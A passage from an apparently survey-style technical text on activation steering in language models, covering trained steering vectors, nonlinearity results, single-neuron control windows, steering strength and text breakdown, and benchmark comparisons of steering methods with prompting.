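2. For each layer, train a predictor $f$ to output 1 for prompts with the concept and 0 for the others. It judges a new activation vector by its distance from the training examples.
3. Compute the predictor's gradient at each training example and average the products of each gradient with itself: $M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$.
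4. Retrain the predictor with the distance between two vectors $x$ and $z$ redefined as $\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M(x-z)}$, which gives more weight to the directions that mattered. Recompute $M$, and repeat.
5. Take the top eigenvector of $M$ for each layer and add it there, multiplied by a chosen strength, at every token position.

The matrix can reveal a direction that averaging the gradients would miss. Suppose the predictor's gradient is (2, 0) on half the examples and (−2, 0) on the other half. The average gradient is zero, but the top eigenvector of $M$ is (1, 0), so the concept depends on the first coordinate. A constant push along that direction would still help half the examples and hurt the rest, as with the cheerful and gloomy users in the previous section.

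Beaglehole and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards poetic and Shakespearean English, and found that they could combine concepts by adding the corresponding vectors. They asked the model how it would explain to its mother why a cookie was missing from the jar. When they added the vectors for Shakespearean English and dishonesty, the model replied in mock-Elizabethan prose and blamed a mouse. They also report that their method could steer some concepts that earlier contrastive methods could not.

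There is no guarantee, though, that the direction that best predicts a concept is the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* shows why with a linear probe. If $\Delta\mu$ is the difference vector and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each group, the ideal probe has weights

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

Suppose the difference vector is (2, 1), and the two coordinates vary independently within each group, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The probe's weights are then (0.5, 4), which is 56 degrees away from the difference vector. The probe gives the first coordinate little weight because it is noisy. Later layers can still respond to that coordinate, though, so pushing along it may be more effective than pushing along the second.

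### Steering the choice of programming language

Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, used gradients in another way after steering with a single neuron proved unreliable. They wanted models to write code in C++. They collected 25 answers to each of 84 problems, such as solving a matrix equation by a standard iterative method. None of the problems named a programming language.

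For each neuron, they multiplied each entry of its up vector by the sigmoid of the matching entry of its gate vector, then multiplied the result by the unembedding matrix. To find a neuron, they ranked them all by the probability this gave to the token "CPP", relative to the average for the top 100 tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the highest-ranked was neuron 6859 in the last layer.

Raising its activation by a fixed amount had a dramatic effect. The model had written C++ in fewer than 10 per cent of its answers to any problem, and now did so almost every time on many of them. Amplifying a neuron chosen for "Python" made nearly all the answers Python. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the model's usual choice was Python or Java.)

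However, the method was brittle, since the best neuron and the best size of push depended heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. The ranking may partly explain this, because it uses each neuron's gate and up vectors but not its output vector.

Sharma and Raman therefore turned to difference vectors. They asked the model to solve each training problem once in C++ and once in Python, subtracted the activations, and sorted the differences into a few clusters. The average of each cluster became a steering vector, and a probe at each layer selected which one to add. They trained the probes by gradient descent while the model generated text, but kept the steering vectors fixed. Giving each cluster its own vector addresses the problem of contrast pairs that fall into groups with different directions.

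In the 3-billion-parameter model, gradient training raised the probes' average accuracy from 40.5 to 55.6 per cent, and their accuracy in the first seven layers from zero to 61.5 per cent. In a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 6.3 to 19.1 per cent, still below the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among that model's three clusters. These figures measure how often the probes picked the expected cluster, not how often the steered model wrote C++, so the study does not establish whether the more elaborate method controls the programming language better than neuron 6859 did.

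### One vector for four tasks

Training does not restrict how a vector achieves its effect. In November 2026, Hewitt used this freedom to test the two claims in Olah's version of the linear representation hypothesis in ordinary language models with common steering goals.

One is "intensity as scaling", in which a longer vector means more of the same feature. Hewitt trained a single vector $v$ that steers for four different tasks at four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. At each strength, it steers for one task alone. In one of the tasks, the model has to answer ordinary requests, such as writing a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, in a way that a language model judges to be negative in tone. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in earlier work, but changed it because the examples were already slightly positive. Training used a likelihood objective with a KL penalty.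 If $L_i$ is such an objective for task $i$, one can look for a vector with these properties by minimising

$$L_1(\alpha_1 v)+L_2(\alpha_2 v)+L_3(\alpha_3 v)+L_4(\alpha_4 v).$$

Increasing the strength of Hewitt's vector for negative sentiment makes the model do something other than write more negative text, contrary to what we would expect under intensity as scaling.

Simple nonlinearities are enough to make this possible. Suppose a later layer has three ReLU neurons whose combined output at strength $\alpha$ is

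$$\text{ReLU}(\alpha-1)-2\,\text{ReLU}(\alpha-2)+\text{ReLU}(\alpha-3).$$

The result is zero up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and returns to zero from 3 onwards. A layer with four such groups of neurons, each tuned to a different range of strengths, could promote a different task in each range. Real models don't need neurons arranged this neatly for Hewitt's finding to hold, because training can search thousands of dimensions for a direction that happens to work.

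The other claim is "composition as addition", in which features combine by adding their vectors. Hewitt trained two vectors, each of which steers well for its own task, so that their sum steers for an unrelated third task. Again a toy layer can do the same. Let $a$ be the strength of the first vector and $b$ the strength of the second:

| Vectors added | Task 1: ReLU(a − b) | Task 2: ReLU(b − a) | Task 3: ReLU(a + b − 1) |
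|---|---|---|---|
| First only (a = 1, b = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only (a = 0, b = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both (a = 1, b = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

How much this damages the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that there is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. A version that treats $v$ and $3v$ as one concept at two intensities is false for Hewitt's vector. The experiments don't test a version that claims only that a linear probe can detect concepts in the activations, because they measure the effect of adding a vector.

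The experiments show that some directions in these models behave very nonlinearly, but not how common such directions are. Hewitt accepts that other directions may be truly linear and that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure. In the Shakespearean mouse example, adding two vectors combined their effects as expected. Hewitt concludes that people who monitor or control models should not assume linearity, and should instead rely on strong evaluations of each intervention.

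### Whether trained vectors are unnatural

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. They were trained by gradient descent to have strange properties, and the model may never use those directions itself. A difference vector at least connects the averages of two sets of states that real texts produced.

Hewitt anticipates the objection and rejects it, arguing that averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that it is unclear why they, or the features of an SAE, should count as more natural than trained vectors. Hewitt adds that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text, citing the papers by Cao's and Wu's groups. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks the distinction is crucial to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but allows that such a definition may exist.

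The point about averages is fair, because the average of two distinct clusters of activations can lie in the empty space between them, where no text would put the model. But better steering is weak evidence of naturalness, because a vector could steer well by pushing the model into a state it never reaches on its own. One could define naturalness by comparing the size of the push with how much the stream varies along $v$ on ordinary text. If the stream often varies by as much as all four strengths require, Hewitt's counterexample applies to the model's normal operation. If only the weakest push is within the usual range, the other three show how the model reacts to unusual inputs.

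Even then, the result would matter for steering, since strong steering often creates unusual inputs. It would matter less to a researcher studying how the model represents sentiment without steering.

There is less evidence of nonlinear representations that arise without such a search. Hewitt cites work in which small recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one step at a time, learned to represent position in nested layers like those of an onion. In large language models, a known example is the days of the week, which lie on a ring. But a ring lies in a plane, so linear methods can still read it, and this example departs less from the hypothesis.

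### What successful steering shows about a model's concepts

A vector that makes a model write cheerfully may be enough for someone who only wants cheerful text. But as with other successful interventions, the model may not use the same mechanism when it writes cheerfully without the vector.

One reason for doubt is that different vectors can produce the same behaviour. In 2024, jacob g w reported finding multiple steering vectors in a language model that trigger very similar behaviours, and the vectors Dunefsky and Cohan got from different examples were also far apart. Vectors that point in very different directions cannot each be the model's one direction for a behaviour. They might share a small component that causes the behaviour, or they might produce it by different routes.

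Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tests more directly whether steering vectors contain the SAE features for their concepts. It covers 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The feature for a vector's concept was among the top 20 in the vector's SAE decomposition at most 0.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance for any combination of method and layer.

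The result could mean that the steering vectors work without using the model's representation of the concept, or that the SAE didn't capture that representation in a single feature. A missing feature therefore doesn't prove that the concept is missing from the vector.

Observing the model without steering would give better evidence. If a vector corresponds to something the model uses, the residual stream should move along it when ordinary text elicits the behaviour, and removing that component should weaken the behaviour. The arithmetic vector from Qwen-1.8B-Base would be a good candidate for this test, because the model can also write out its steps when prompted to. If the stream does not move along the vector in those cases, the vector produces step-by-step reasoning in a different way than the prompt does.

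## How strongly to push before the text breaks down

Every steering vector needs a strength that changes the model's behaviour without breaking down the text. That strength is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the residual stream, which varies enormously between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports average lengths of about 1,577 at one layer of a small Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A push of length 10 is less than 1 per cent of the Qwen stream's length but 29 per cent of the Llama stream's.

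In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, from June 2026, Hongliang Liu proposes a common scale for steering with single neurons.

### Measuring a push by the turn it causes

Normalisation discards the stream's length before each later layer, so Liu measures how far a push turns the stream towards the neuron's output vector. Let $r$ be the stream, $v$ the output vector and $t$ the steering strength. The new stream is $r + tv$, and the cosine of its angle with $v$ is

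$$\cos\theta = \frac{(r+tv)\cdot v}{\lVert r+tv\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so $r \cdot v$ is usually close to zero. The numerator is then $t\lVert v\rVert^2$, and by Pythagoras's theorem the new stream has length $\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + t^2\lVert v\rVert^2}$. Dividing top and bottom by $\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert$ gives

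$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}, \qquad g = \frac{t}{B}, \qquad B = \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

$B$ is the strength at which the push is as long as the stream itself. Liu calls it the coherence budget.

Suppose the stream has length 50 and the output vector has length 0.5, so $B$ is 100. A behaviour that flips at a cosine of 0.3 needs $g = 0.3/\sqrt{1-0.3^2} = 0.314$, which is a strength of about 31. If the text collapses at 1.5 times $B$, that is a strength of 150 and a cosine of 0.83. Any strength between 31 and 150 should then change the behaviour and leave the text readable. Liu calls this range the control window. If the text collapsed at a strength of 25, there would be no window, and the neuron could not control the behaviour at any strength.

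In six models, the measured cosines matched the formula to two decimal places. This confirms that output vectors are nearly at right angles to the stream, but it isn't evidence about behaviour. A few neurons were exceptions because they were already quite active. In the example, a cosine that starts at 0.24 reaches 0.3 at a strength of about 7 instead of 31.

Liu concedes that the rule is "close to a definition", since coherent control means that the behaviour flips before the text collapses. The rule has empirical content only if one can work out the flip and collapse points before steering, and Liu does not claim to do this fully for either. The collapse point can be calculated from the weights and one ordinary forward pass, up to a factor that depends on the model family. The flip point mostly has to be measured, though the type of behaviour gives a rough guide.

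### Where the text collapses

To find where the text breaks down, Liu pushed 24 random neurons in each model increasingly hard until the output contained too few distinct pairs of neighbouring words. The table gives the average breakdown point as a multiple of $B$. The last column is the participation ratio, roughly the number of coordinates across which the stream's length is spread.

| Model | Collapse point | Participation ratio |
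|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 B | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 B | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 B | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 B | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 B | 18.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 B | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 B | 184 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 B | 1.1 |

The five Qwen and Llama models have similar averages, from 1.37 to 1.65. Individual neurons varied more, with a standard deviation of about a third of the average in each model. For a neuron with a $B$ of 100, a collapse point anywhere from 100 to 200 would not be unusual.

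Gemma-3 is about five times more fragile. Liu attributes this to a single coordinate that accounts for almost the whole length of the model's stream. Suppose that coordinate is 48 and the rest of the stream has length 14, for a total length of 50. A push of 0.31 times 50, or 15.5, is less than a third of the total length but larger than the 14 outside the big coordinate. If that remainder holds most of what the model is computing, the push overwhelms it.

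This makes sense for Gemma, but it does not give a rule for other models. Phi's stream is also fairly concentrated, yet Phi is as robust as the Qwen models. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the collapse point and the participation ratio is 0.67, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Anyone using the formula on a new model family would have to measure that family's collapse factor first.

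Gemma-3's normalisation of the MLP's output also limits how far a single neuron can push. Liu fixed the activations of four neurons at values from −80 to 80, and the cosine never rose above 0.19. Adding the output vector directly to the residual stream raised the cosine further, but the text broke down at about 0.3.

### Forecasts for fifteen neurons

Liu next forecast the collapse points of 15 new neurons in five models before pushing any of them. The forecasts, expressed as cosines, were off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80 per cent of a model's layers.

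An error of 0.14 in the cosine can mean a large error in the predicted collapse strength, because the cosine hardly changes at high strengths. With a $B$ of 100, a forecast of 0.83 puts the collapse at about 150, but the text would collapse at 95 if the true cosine were 0.69 and at 400 if it were 0.97. The forecasts also included an adjustment for each neuron's depth in the model, which seems to have added little. Going by the individual values in the paper, guessing 0.83 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.30 for every Gemma neuron would have given the same average error.

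Liu also predicted whether each of the 15 neurons would have a control window, and was right for 11. Always guessing "yes" would have been right for the 10 that had one. Liu therefore treats the collapse error as the main result.

The flip points were harder to forecast. Liu expected a cosine of 0.45 for nearly all of these neurons, but the measured values ranged from 0.22 to 0.70. Two neurons close to the end of their models did not affect the behaviour at any strength that kept the text coherent, probably because too few layers remained to pass on the effect. Liu had forecast windows for both, but counts them as consistent with the rule because they have no flip point to compare with the collapse point, which means that a neuron with no effect can never count against the rule.

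All of this evidence comes from Liu's own experiments, and no other group seems to have tested the formula on single neurons yet.

### From addition to multiplication, and from English to Chinese

Two harmless behaviours that a program can score without a judge show the control window most clearly. In one, a single neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply when it should add. Given "3 + 4 =", the steered model writes "3 × 4 = 12". It starts multiplying at a cosine of about 0.3 and computes correct products until the text breaks down at about 0.84.

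Pushing a neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switches the answer from English to Chinese, with nearly the same limits of 0.32 and 0.84. When asked in English what a computer is, the steered model answers sensibly in Chinese. It switched to Chinese on all 12 test prompts, even when the prompt told it to answer only in English. For each of these two neurons, Liu also pushed ten random neurons from the same layer, matched for $B$. None of them produced the switch, and the models went on adding correctly or writing fluent English.

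The two neurons differ in how soon their effect appears. Well inside the window, the language changes at the first new token. Near the lower limit, it changes later. The switch typically took 96 tokens at a cosine of 0.20, but only one at 0.28. The arithmetic neuron had no effect within the first six tokens at any of 13 strengths, and its effect usually appeared at the eighth. Part of this delay may be the time it takes to write "3 × 4 =" before the product. Someone who checked only the next token would have missed this neuron.

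Liu also removed the push partway through the answer. The arithmetic model mostly went back to adding, but the language model usually continued in Chinese because of the Chinese text it had already produced. When Liu gave the unsteered model a Chinese opening, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts.

Other behaviours can need a larger turn. A neuron in Qwen3.5-2B makes the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible", but only at a cosine of about 0.6. Some behaviours may have no such neuron. Liu tried 1,200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to make the model answer in JSON, a data format, instead of prose, and none worked. A quicker check of 57,344 neurons found many that promoted an opening bracket, but none of the best candidates produced valid JSON on most prompts. A search for a neuron that reverses the order of a sorted list also failed.

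### Why a gradient can miss a controlling neuron

Both of the neurons that switch behaviour rank very low by gradient. The language neuron is in the bottom few per cent of its model, and the arithmetic neuron ranks last in a pool of 61.

A gradient measures the effect of a very small push, and some neurons have no effect until the push is large. Liu describes this with a curve for the margin $M$, the logit difference between the new behaviour and the old one, as a function of the cosine $c$:

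$$M(c) = M_0 + \alpha c + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta c^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the slope at zero and $\beta$ is the curvature. The behaviour flips when $M$ rises above zero. Suppose $M_0$ is −1 for two neurons, the first with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 20$, and the second with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

| Cosine | Margin with the curved neuron | Margin with the straight neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
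| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | +5.4 | −0.2 |

The curved neuron flips the behaviour at a cosine of 0.32, but the straight neuron has not flipped it by the time the text breaks down. A gradient ranking still scores the curved neuron zero and places it below the straight one.

A model can easily contain such a curve. If a later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(10c - 2)$, its output stays at zero until $c$ reaches 0.2, so the initial slope is also zero. This resembles the flat regions that make gradients miss saturated neurons, except that here the effect has not started yet. Liu found that the output vectors of many controlling neurons are almost at right angles to the direction that directly promotes the behaviour, so later layers have to turn the push into an effect.

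The length of the output vector can also distort a gradient ranking. Doubling $\lVert v\rVert$ doubles the gradient per unit of activation but halves $B$, so the text breaks down at half the strength. A ranking by gradient therefore favours neurons that break the text at the lowest strengths. Their windows may still be as wide as those of other neurons when measured in units of $B$.

In a comparison on Qwen2.5-3B, the 20 neurons with the highest gradients included none of four known controlling neurons. A screen that compares activations between two sets of prompts and then filters the candidates returned 19 neurons, including all four. The comparison probably favours the screen, because Liu had found most of the paper's controlling neurons by comparing activations. Neurons that only a gradient can find would not have been among the known ones.

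Liu tested only the local gradient of the next token and makes no claim about integrated gradients or gradients over longer generated text. Integrated gradients would at least measure the slope at larger pushes if their range included them. Ordinary attribution scores can work well for some behaviours, as they did for the neurons that control calls to nonexistent tools.

Measuring curvature instead does not solve the problem. Curvature ranked the arithmetic neuron first in the pool of 61, but when Liu scanned 200 neurons in two Qwen models, those with the highest curvature had no effect on arithmetic. Curvature also did not reliably predict flip points.

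### What happens to the words as strength increases

The same limits appear when researchers steer with difference vectors instead of neurons. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which each unit of steering strength adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. Suppose three words could come next, and each unit of a joy vector adds 0 to the logit of "the", 2 to that of "glad" and 3 to that of "ecstatic".

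| Strength | "the" | "glad" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 14% | 86% |

As the steering strength increases, "glad" becomes more likely and then less likely, because "ecstatic" overtakes it. Several cheerful words are likely at a moderate strength, but only one is at a high strength, and the model will tend to repeat it.

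In a real transformer, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output eventually stops depending on the prompt. The later layers receive normalised inputs, so what they add to the stream has a limited size, while the steering vector can grow without limit. After the final normalisation, only the steering vector's direction remains. If $U$ is the unembedding matrix, the logits approach

$$U\,\text{norm}(v).$$

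With a vector for joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

The loss on general text rises slowly at first. At small strengths it grows with the square of the strength, so if a strength of 1 raises the loss by 0.01, a strength of 2 raises it by about 0.04. The researchers found this pattern, and a levelling-off at very high strengths, in eleven language models. They conclude that steering always makes a model worse overall, meaning on average over general text. Steering can still improve a particular task, as it did for the small Qwen model's mathematics by stopping the model from looping.

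### Tests with language vectors

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) shows how much switching a model's language can damage its other abilities. Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese while it answered 200 school-level science questions.

| Steering | Correct | Gave a valid answer | Reasoned in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate | 80.5% | 87.0% | 98% |
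| Strong | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The strong setting is the best if language is the only criterion. Moderate steering lowered accuracy mainly because some answers were in the wrong format, and 92.5 per cent of the valid answers were correct.

The direction of the push mattered as well as its size. At one layer, the language vector made 99.4 per cent of the characters Chinese, while a random vector of the same length made 2.7 per cent Chinese. Some larger models drifted towards English under random pushes, so a switch to English is weaker evidence that a vector is specific.

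Srivastav's results fit only parts of Liu's account. Srivastav tried every layer of six models and could steer each model into Chinese at some combination of layer and strength. In Gemma-4-12B, 20.9 per cent of outputs were mostly Chinese without heavy repetition, compared with 13.7 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 6.6 per cent in Qwen 3.5-9B. Gemma-3's fragility may therefore not extend to newer Gemma models, although this is not a direct test because the strengths were not in units of $B$.

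Liu expects late layers to leave more room for control, because the residual stream vector gets longer with depth and $B$ grows with it. But Srivastav found that strong steering typically started to fail about three quarters of the way through a model. Srivastav measured strength in units of the average gap between the two languages at the layer being steered, so the same strength setting could produce a much larger push in a late layer.

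Success can also depend on how widely a researcher searches. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu (2026) reported that an English-to-Chinese vector worked in only 3 of 19 models, although it switched 99.1 per cent of prompts in those three. Srivastav swept over layers and strengths, and so had many more chances to find a setting that worked in each model.

### Whether the angle is enough

*Angular Steering* (2025) proposes rotating the stream towards a vector while keeping its length fixed, which makes sense if only direction matters. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. Probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity worked about as well on normalised streams as on the originals, but barely worked on length alone. This supports the idea that direction carries the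 concept.

But length affected the text's fluency. When the researchers turned the stream to a cosine of 0.7, lengthening it by 20 per cent at the same angle lowered perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect. The next layer's normalised input is the same either way, so the difference must arise when later layers add their outputs. An output of length 10, for example, turns a stream of length 60 less than one of length 50. Liu's claim that normalisation discards length therefore holds for each layer's input but not for the stream as a whole.

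Pushes that turn the stream by the same angle can also do different kinds of damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared three pushes in a small Qwen model: suppressing one SAE feature, suppressing three features together, and pushing in random directions. All three turned the stream by about 50 degrees and made it roughly one and a half times as long. Suppressing the three features sometimes produced a tomato soup recipe with meaningless codes in place of its contents. This kind of failure occurred in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random directions.

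Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's result matters for Liu's formula because Liu measured the collapse points on random neurons. Researchers choose steering vectors because later layers respond to them, so those vectors may break the text at a lower strength. For the two switching neurons, however, the text collapsed at roughly the strength the formula predicted.

### Noticing the breakdown

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes two ways that steered text breaks down. Some small models repeat a word, as in "contentment contentment", and others produce a jumble. Perplexity rose above 2,400 when a Qwen2.5 model began mixing in Chinese. Repeated words are easy to predict and so have low perplexity, which means a researcher who looks only for high perplexity will miss repetition.

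Counting distinct pairs of words catches both failures in English. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces finds hardly any words to compare and gives even endless repetition a perfect score. Liu therefore counts distinct characters in Chinese. Simple detectors can also miss repeated phrases. In one of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's tests, the usual detector for loops and very short answers found no broken outputs, but only 12 of 96 passed a stricter check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary. Without steering, 89 of 96 passed.

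### Choosing a strength

It helps to express the strength as a fraction of the stream's length, as the *Neuron Persona Library* did. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends this because streams get longer as models get larger. The fraction is Liu's $g$, so 0.3 turns the stream by a similar amount in any model.

The right fraction still depends on the behaviour and the direction. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that the strength at which answers broke down varied considerably between SAE features. Answers tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, which made the limit hard to locate. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), text from Qwen2.5-7B lost coherence sooner when steered towards an extreme persona than towards a neutral one.

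The strength needed also depends on how likely the model is to show the behaviour before steering. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) steered models towards a longer time horizon, and the probability of that horizon followed an almost perfect S-shaped curve as the strength rose from 0 to 1. It reached 50 per cent at a median strength of 0.33 in one prompt condition and 0.47 in another. Steering would produce this curve if each unit of strength added a constant amount to the logit difference. For example, a model that starts at −4 and gains 12 per unit reaches 50 per cent at a strength of 0.33, while one that starts at −6 with the same gain needs 0.5. In one condition, Gemma2-2B gave the longer horizon a probability of 93 per cent before steering, so it had no 50 per cent threshold to measure.

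Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the highest strength that does not cause obvious breakdown, then choosing the lower strength that brings out the behaviour most while keeping the rise in loss acceptable. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses a simpler procedure. For each practice example, the researchers start at a strength of 15 and lower it by 1 at a time until the model stops repeating itself. They then use the average of these limits on new examples. This average can be too high for many prompts. If three prompts have limits of 6, 8 and 13, the average is 9, which breaks the text on two of them.

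Sometimes no single strength works for every prompt. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) proves this for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it word by word. If the hardest prompt to steer needs a strength at which the text breaks down, every constant strength either fails on that prompt or damages some of the output. In the example with a $B$ of 100, a strength of 40 would be enough for prompts that flip at 25 or 31, but not for one that flips at 160, beyond the collapse point of 150. Adjusting the strength to each prompt would avoid pushing the easy ones harder than necessary, but the last prompt would need a different vector.

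## How steering methods compare with each other and with prompting

Even at a well-chosen strength, a steering vector may work less well than a sentence in the prompt. In January 2025, researchers tested many steering methods and prompting on the same tasks, and prompting clearly outperformed the steering methods. Newer methods have closed much of the gap and sometimes outperform prompting, but many steering methods still damage a model's other abilities more than prompting does.

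### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers comparing steering methods should have the model write whole answers, because a vector that changes its choice between "A" and "B" may not change what it writes freely. They should also tune every method equally, and choose the strength using different prompts from the ones they report results on. Otherwise, a method tried at 14 strengths can beat one tried at two just because it had more chances.

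Behaviour, relevance and fluency need separate scores, because a model steered to talk like a pirate can show the behaviour by repeating "pirate" and still give a useless answer. Testing unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, catches damage that is not visible in short answers. Steering with a random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all, and comparing the results with those from a plain instruction in the prompt shows whether steering was necessary.

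*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) keeps each method's settings fixed while testing whether the method controls the model, preserves its abilities and holds up under stress. This is closer to real use, where nobody can retune the steering strength for each user. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) extends such tests beyond English to language switching, where a model can change language but lose the meaning.

### AxBench

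*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The comparison covered steering at two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features, so many concern particular words rather than broad ideas. The training data for each concept contained 72 answers written by GPT-4o-mini with the concept and 72 ordinary answers without it.

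In the steering test, the model answered ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths. The researchers used five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five for the final score. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}.$$

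An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A fluent answer that leaves out the concept scores 0 even if its other two ratings are both 2, which would give an ordinary average of 1.33. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. Unlike steering, prompting had no strength to tune, so if anything the procedure favoured steering.

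A separate test measured detection, meaning how well each method tells texts with the concept from texts without it. Some of the texts without it used a related word in a different sense. The score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
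| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained for detection and steering) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for steering only | 0.912 | 0.026 |

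A method's detection score poorly predicted how well it steered. Difference vectors were among the best detectors but got about a quarter of prompting's steering score. Choosing SAE features with labelled texts greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Detection was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

Prompting scored higher than ReFT-r1 in both models, but by a wide margin only in the larger one. In Gemma-2-2B, prompting scored about 0.7, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 and 0.51 at the two layers. In Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 and 0.40.

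### How the ranking has changed

Vectors trained only to steer can score much higher than 0.026. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, which introduced RePS, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) varied the steering strength at random during training and searched more widely for good training settings. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a vector with the same kind of objective then scored 0.788 instead of 0.024. Preference training raised this to 0.892. Prompting still scored higher in larger models, with 1.547 against 1.269 for steering on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

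*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trained the steering vector's strength together with its direction, which removed the need to search for a strength afterwards. It added the vector at only four prompt tokens, at the beginning and end of the prompt, instead of at every token. On 100 concepts in Qwen2.5-32B, this method scored 1.102, compared with 1.060 for prompting.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, examined how prompting itself changes the residual stream. They ran a model on the same answer with and without the steering instruction and subtracted the two streams. The difference was large at some tokens and tiny at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. Their method therefore sets a strength for each token:

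$$r \leftarrow r + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot r + b)\,z.$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. If $w\cdot r + b$ is 3 at one token and −1 at the next, the method adds $3\alpha z$ at the first and nothing at the second. A neuron without a gate contributes a term of the same form. The best version adds such a term in every layer and is trained to reproduce the residual streams of a model given the instruction.

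It scored 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, just above prompting. On Gemma-2-2B it scored 0.871 against prompting's 0.731, but the answers became noticeably less relevant. The table shows results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the setting most of these studies share.

| Method | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Token-specific steering, all layers | 1.120 | Heyman and Vandeputte |
| Prompting | 1.075 | AxBench |
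| Constant vectors, all layers | 1.053 | Heyman and Vandeputte |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 0.905 | *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* |
| RePS vector at every token | 0.892 | RePS paper |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | AxBench |
| LoRA | 0.602 | AxBench |
| Difference vector | 0.322 | AxBench |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | AxBench |

These studies used the same concepts and scoring scale, but tuned their methods separately and took the prompting score from AxBench instead of measuring it again. Small gaps between scores are therefore weak evidence that one method is better. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) repeated the SAE test on this layer with a different judge and its own sample of instructions, and got 0.293 instead of 0.191. That difference is more than twice token-specific steering's lead over prompting.

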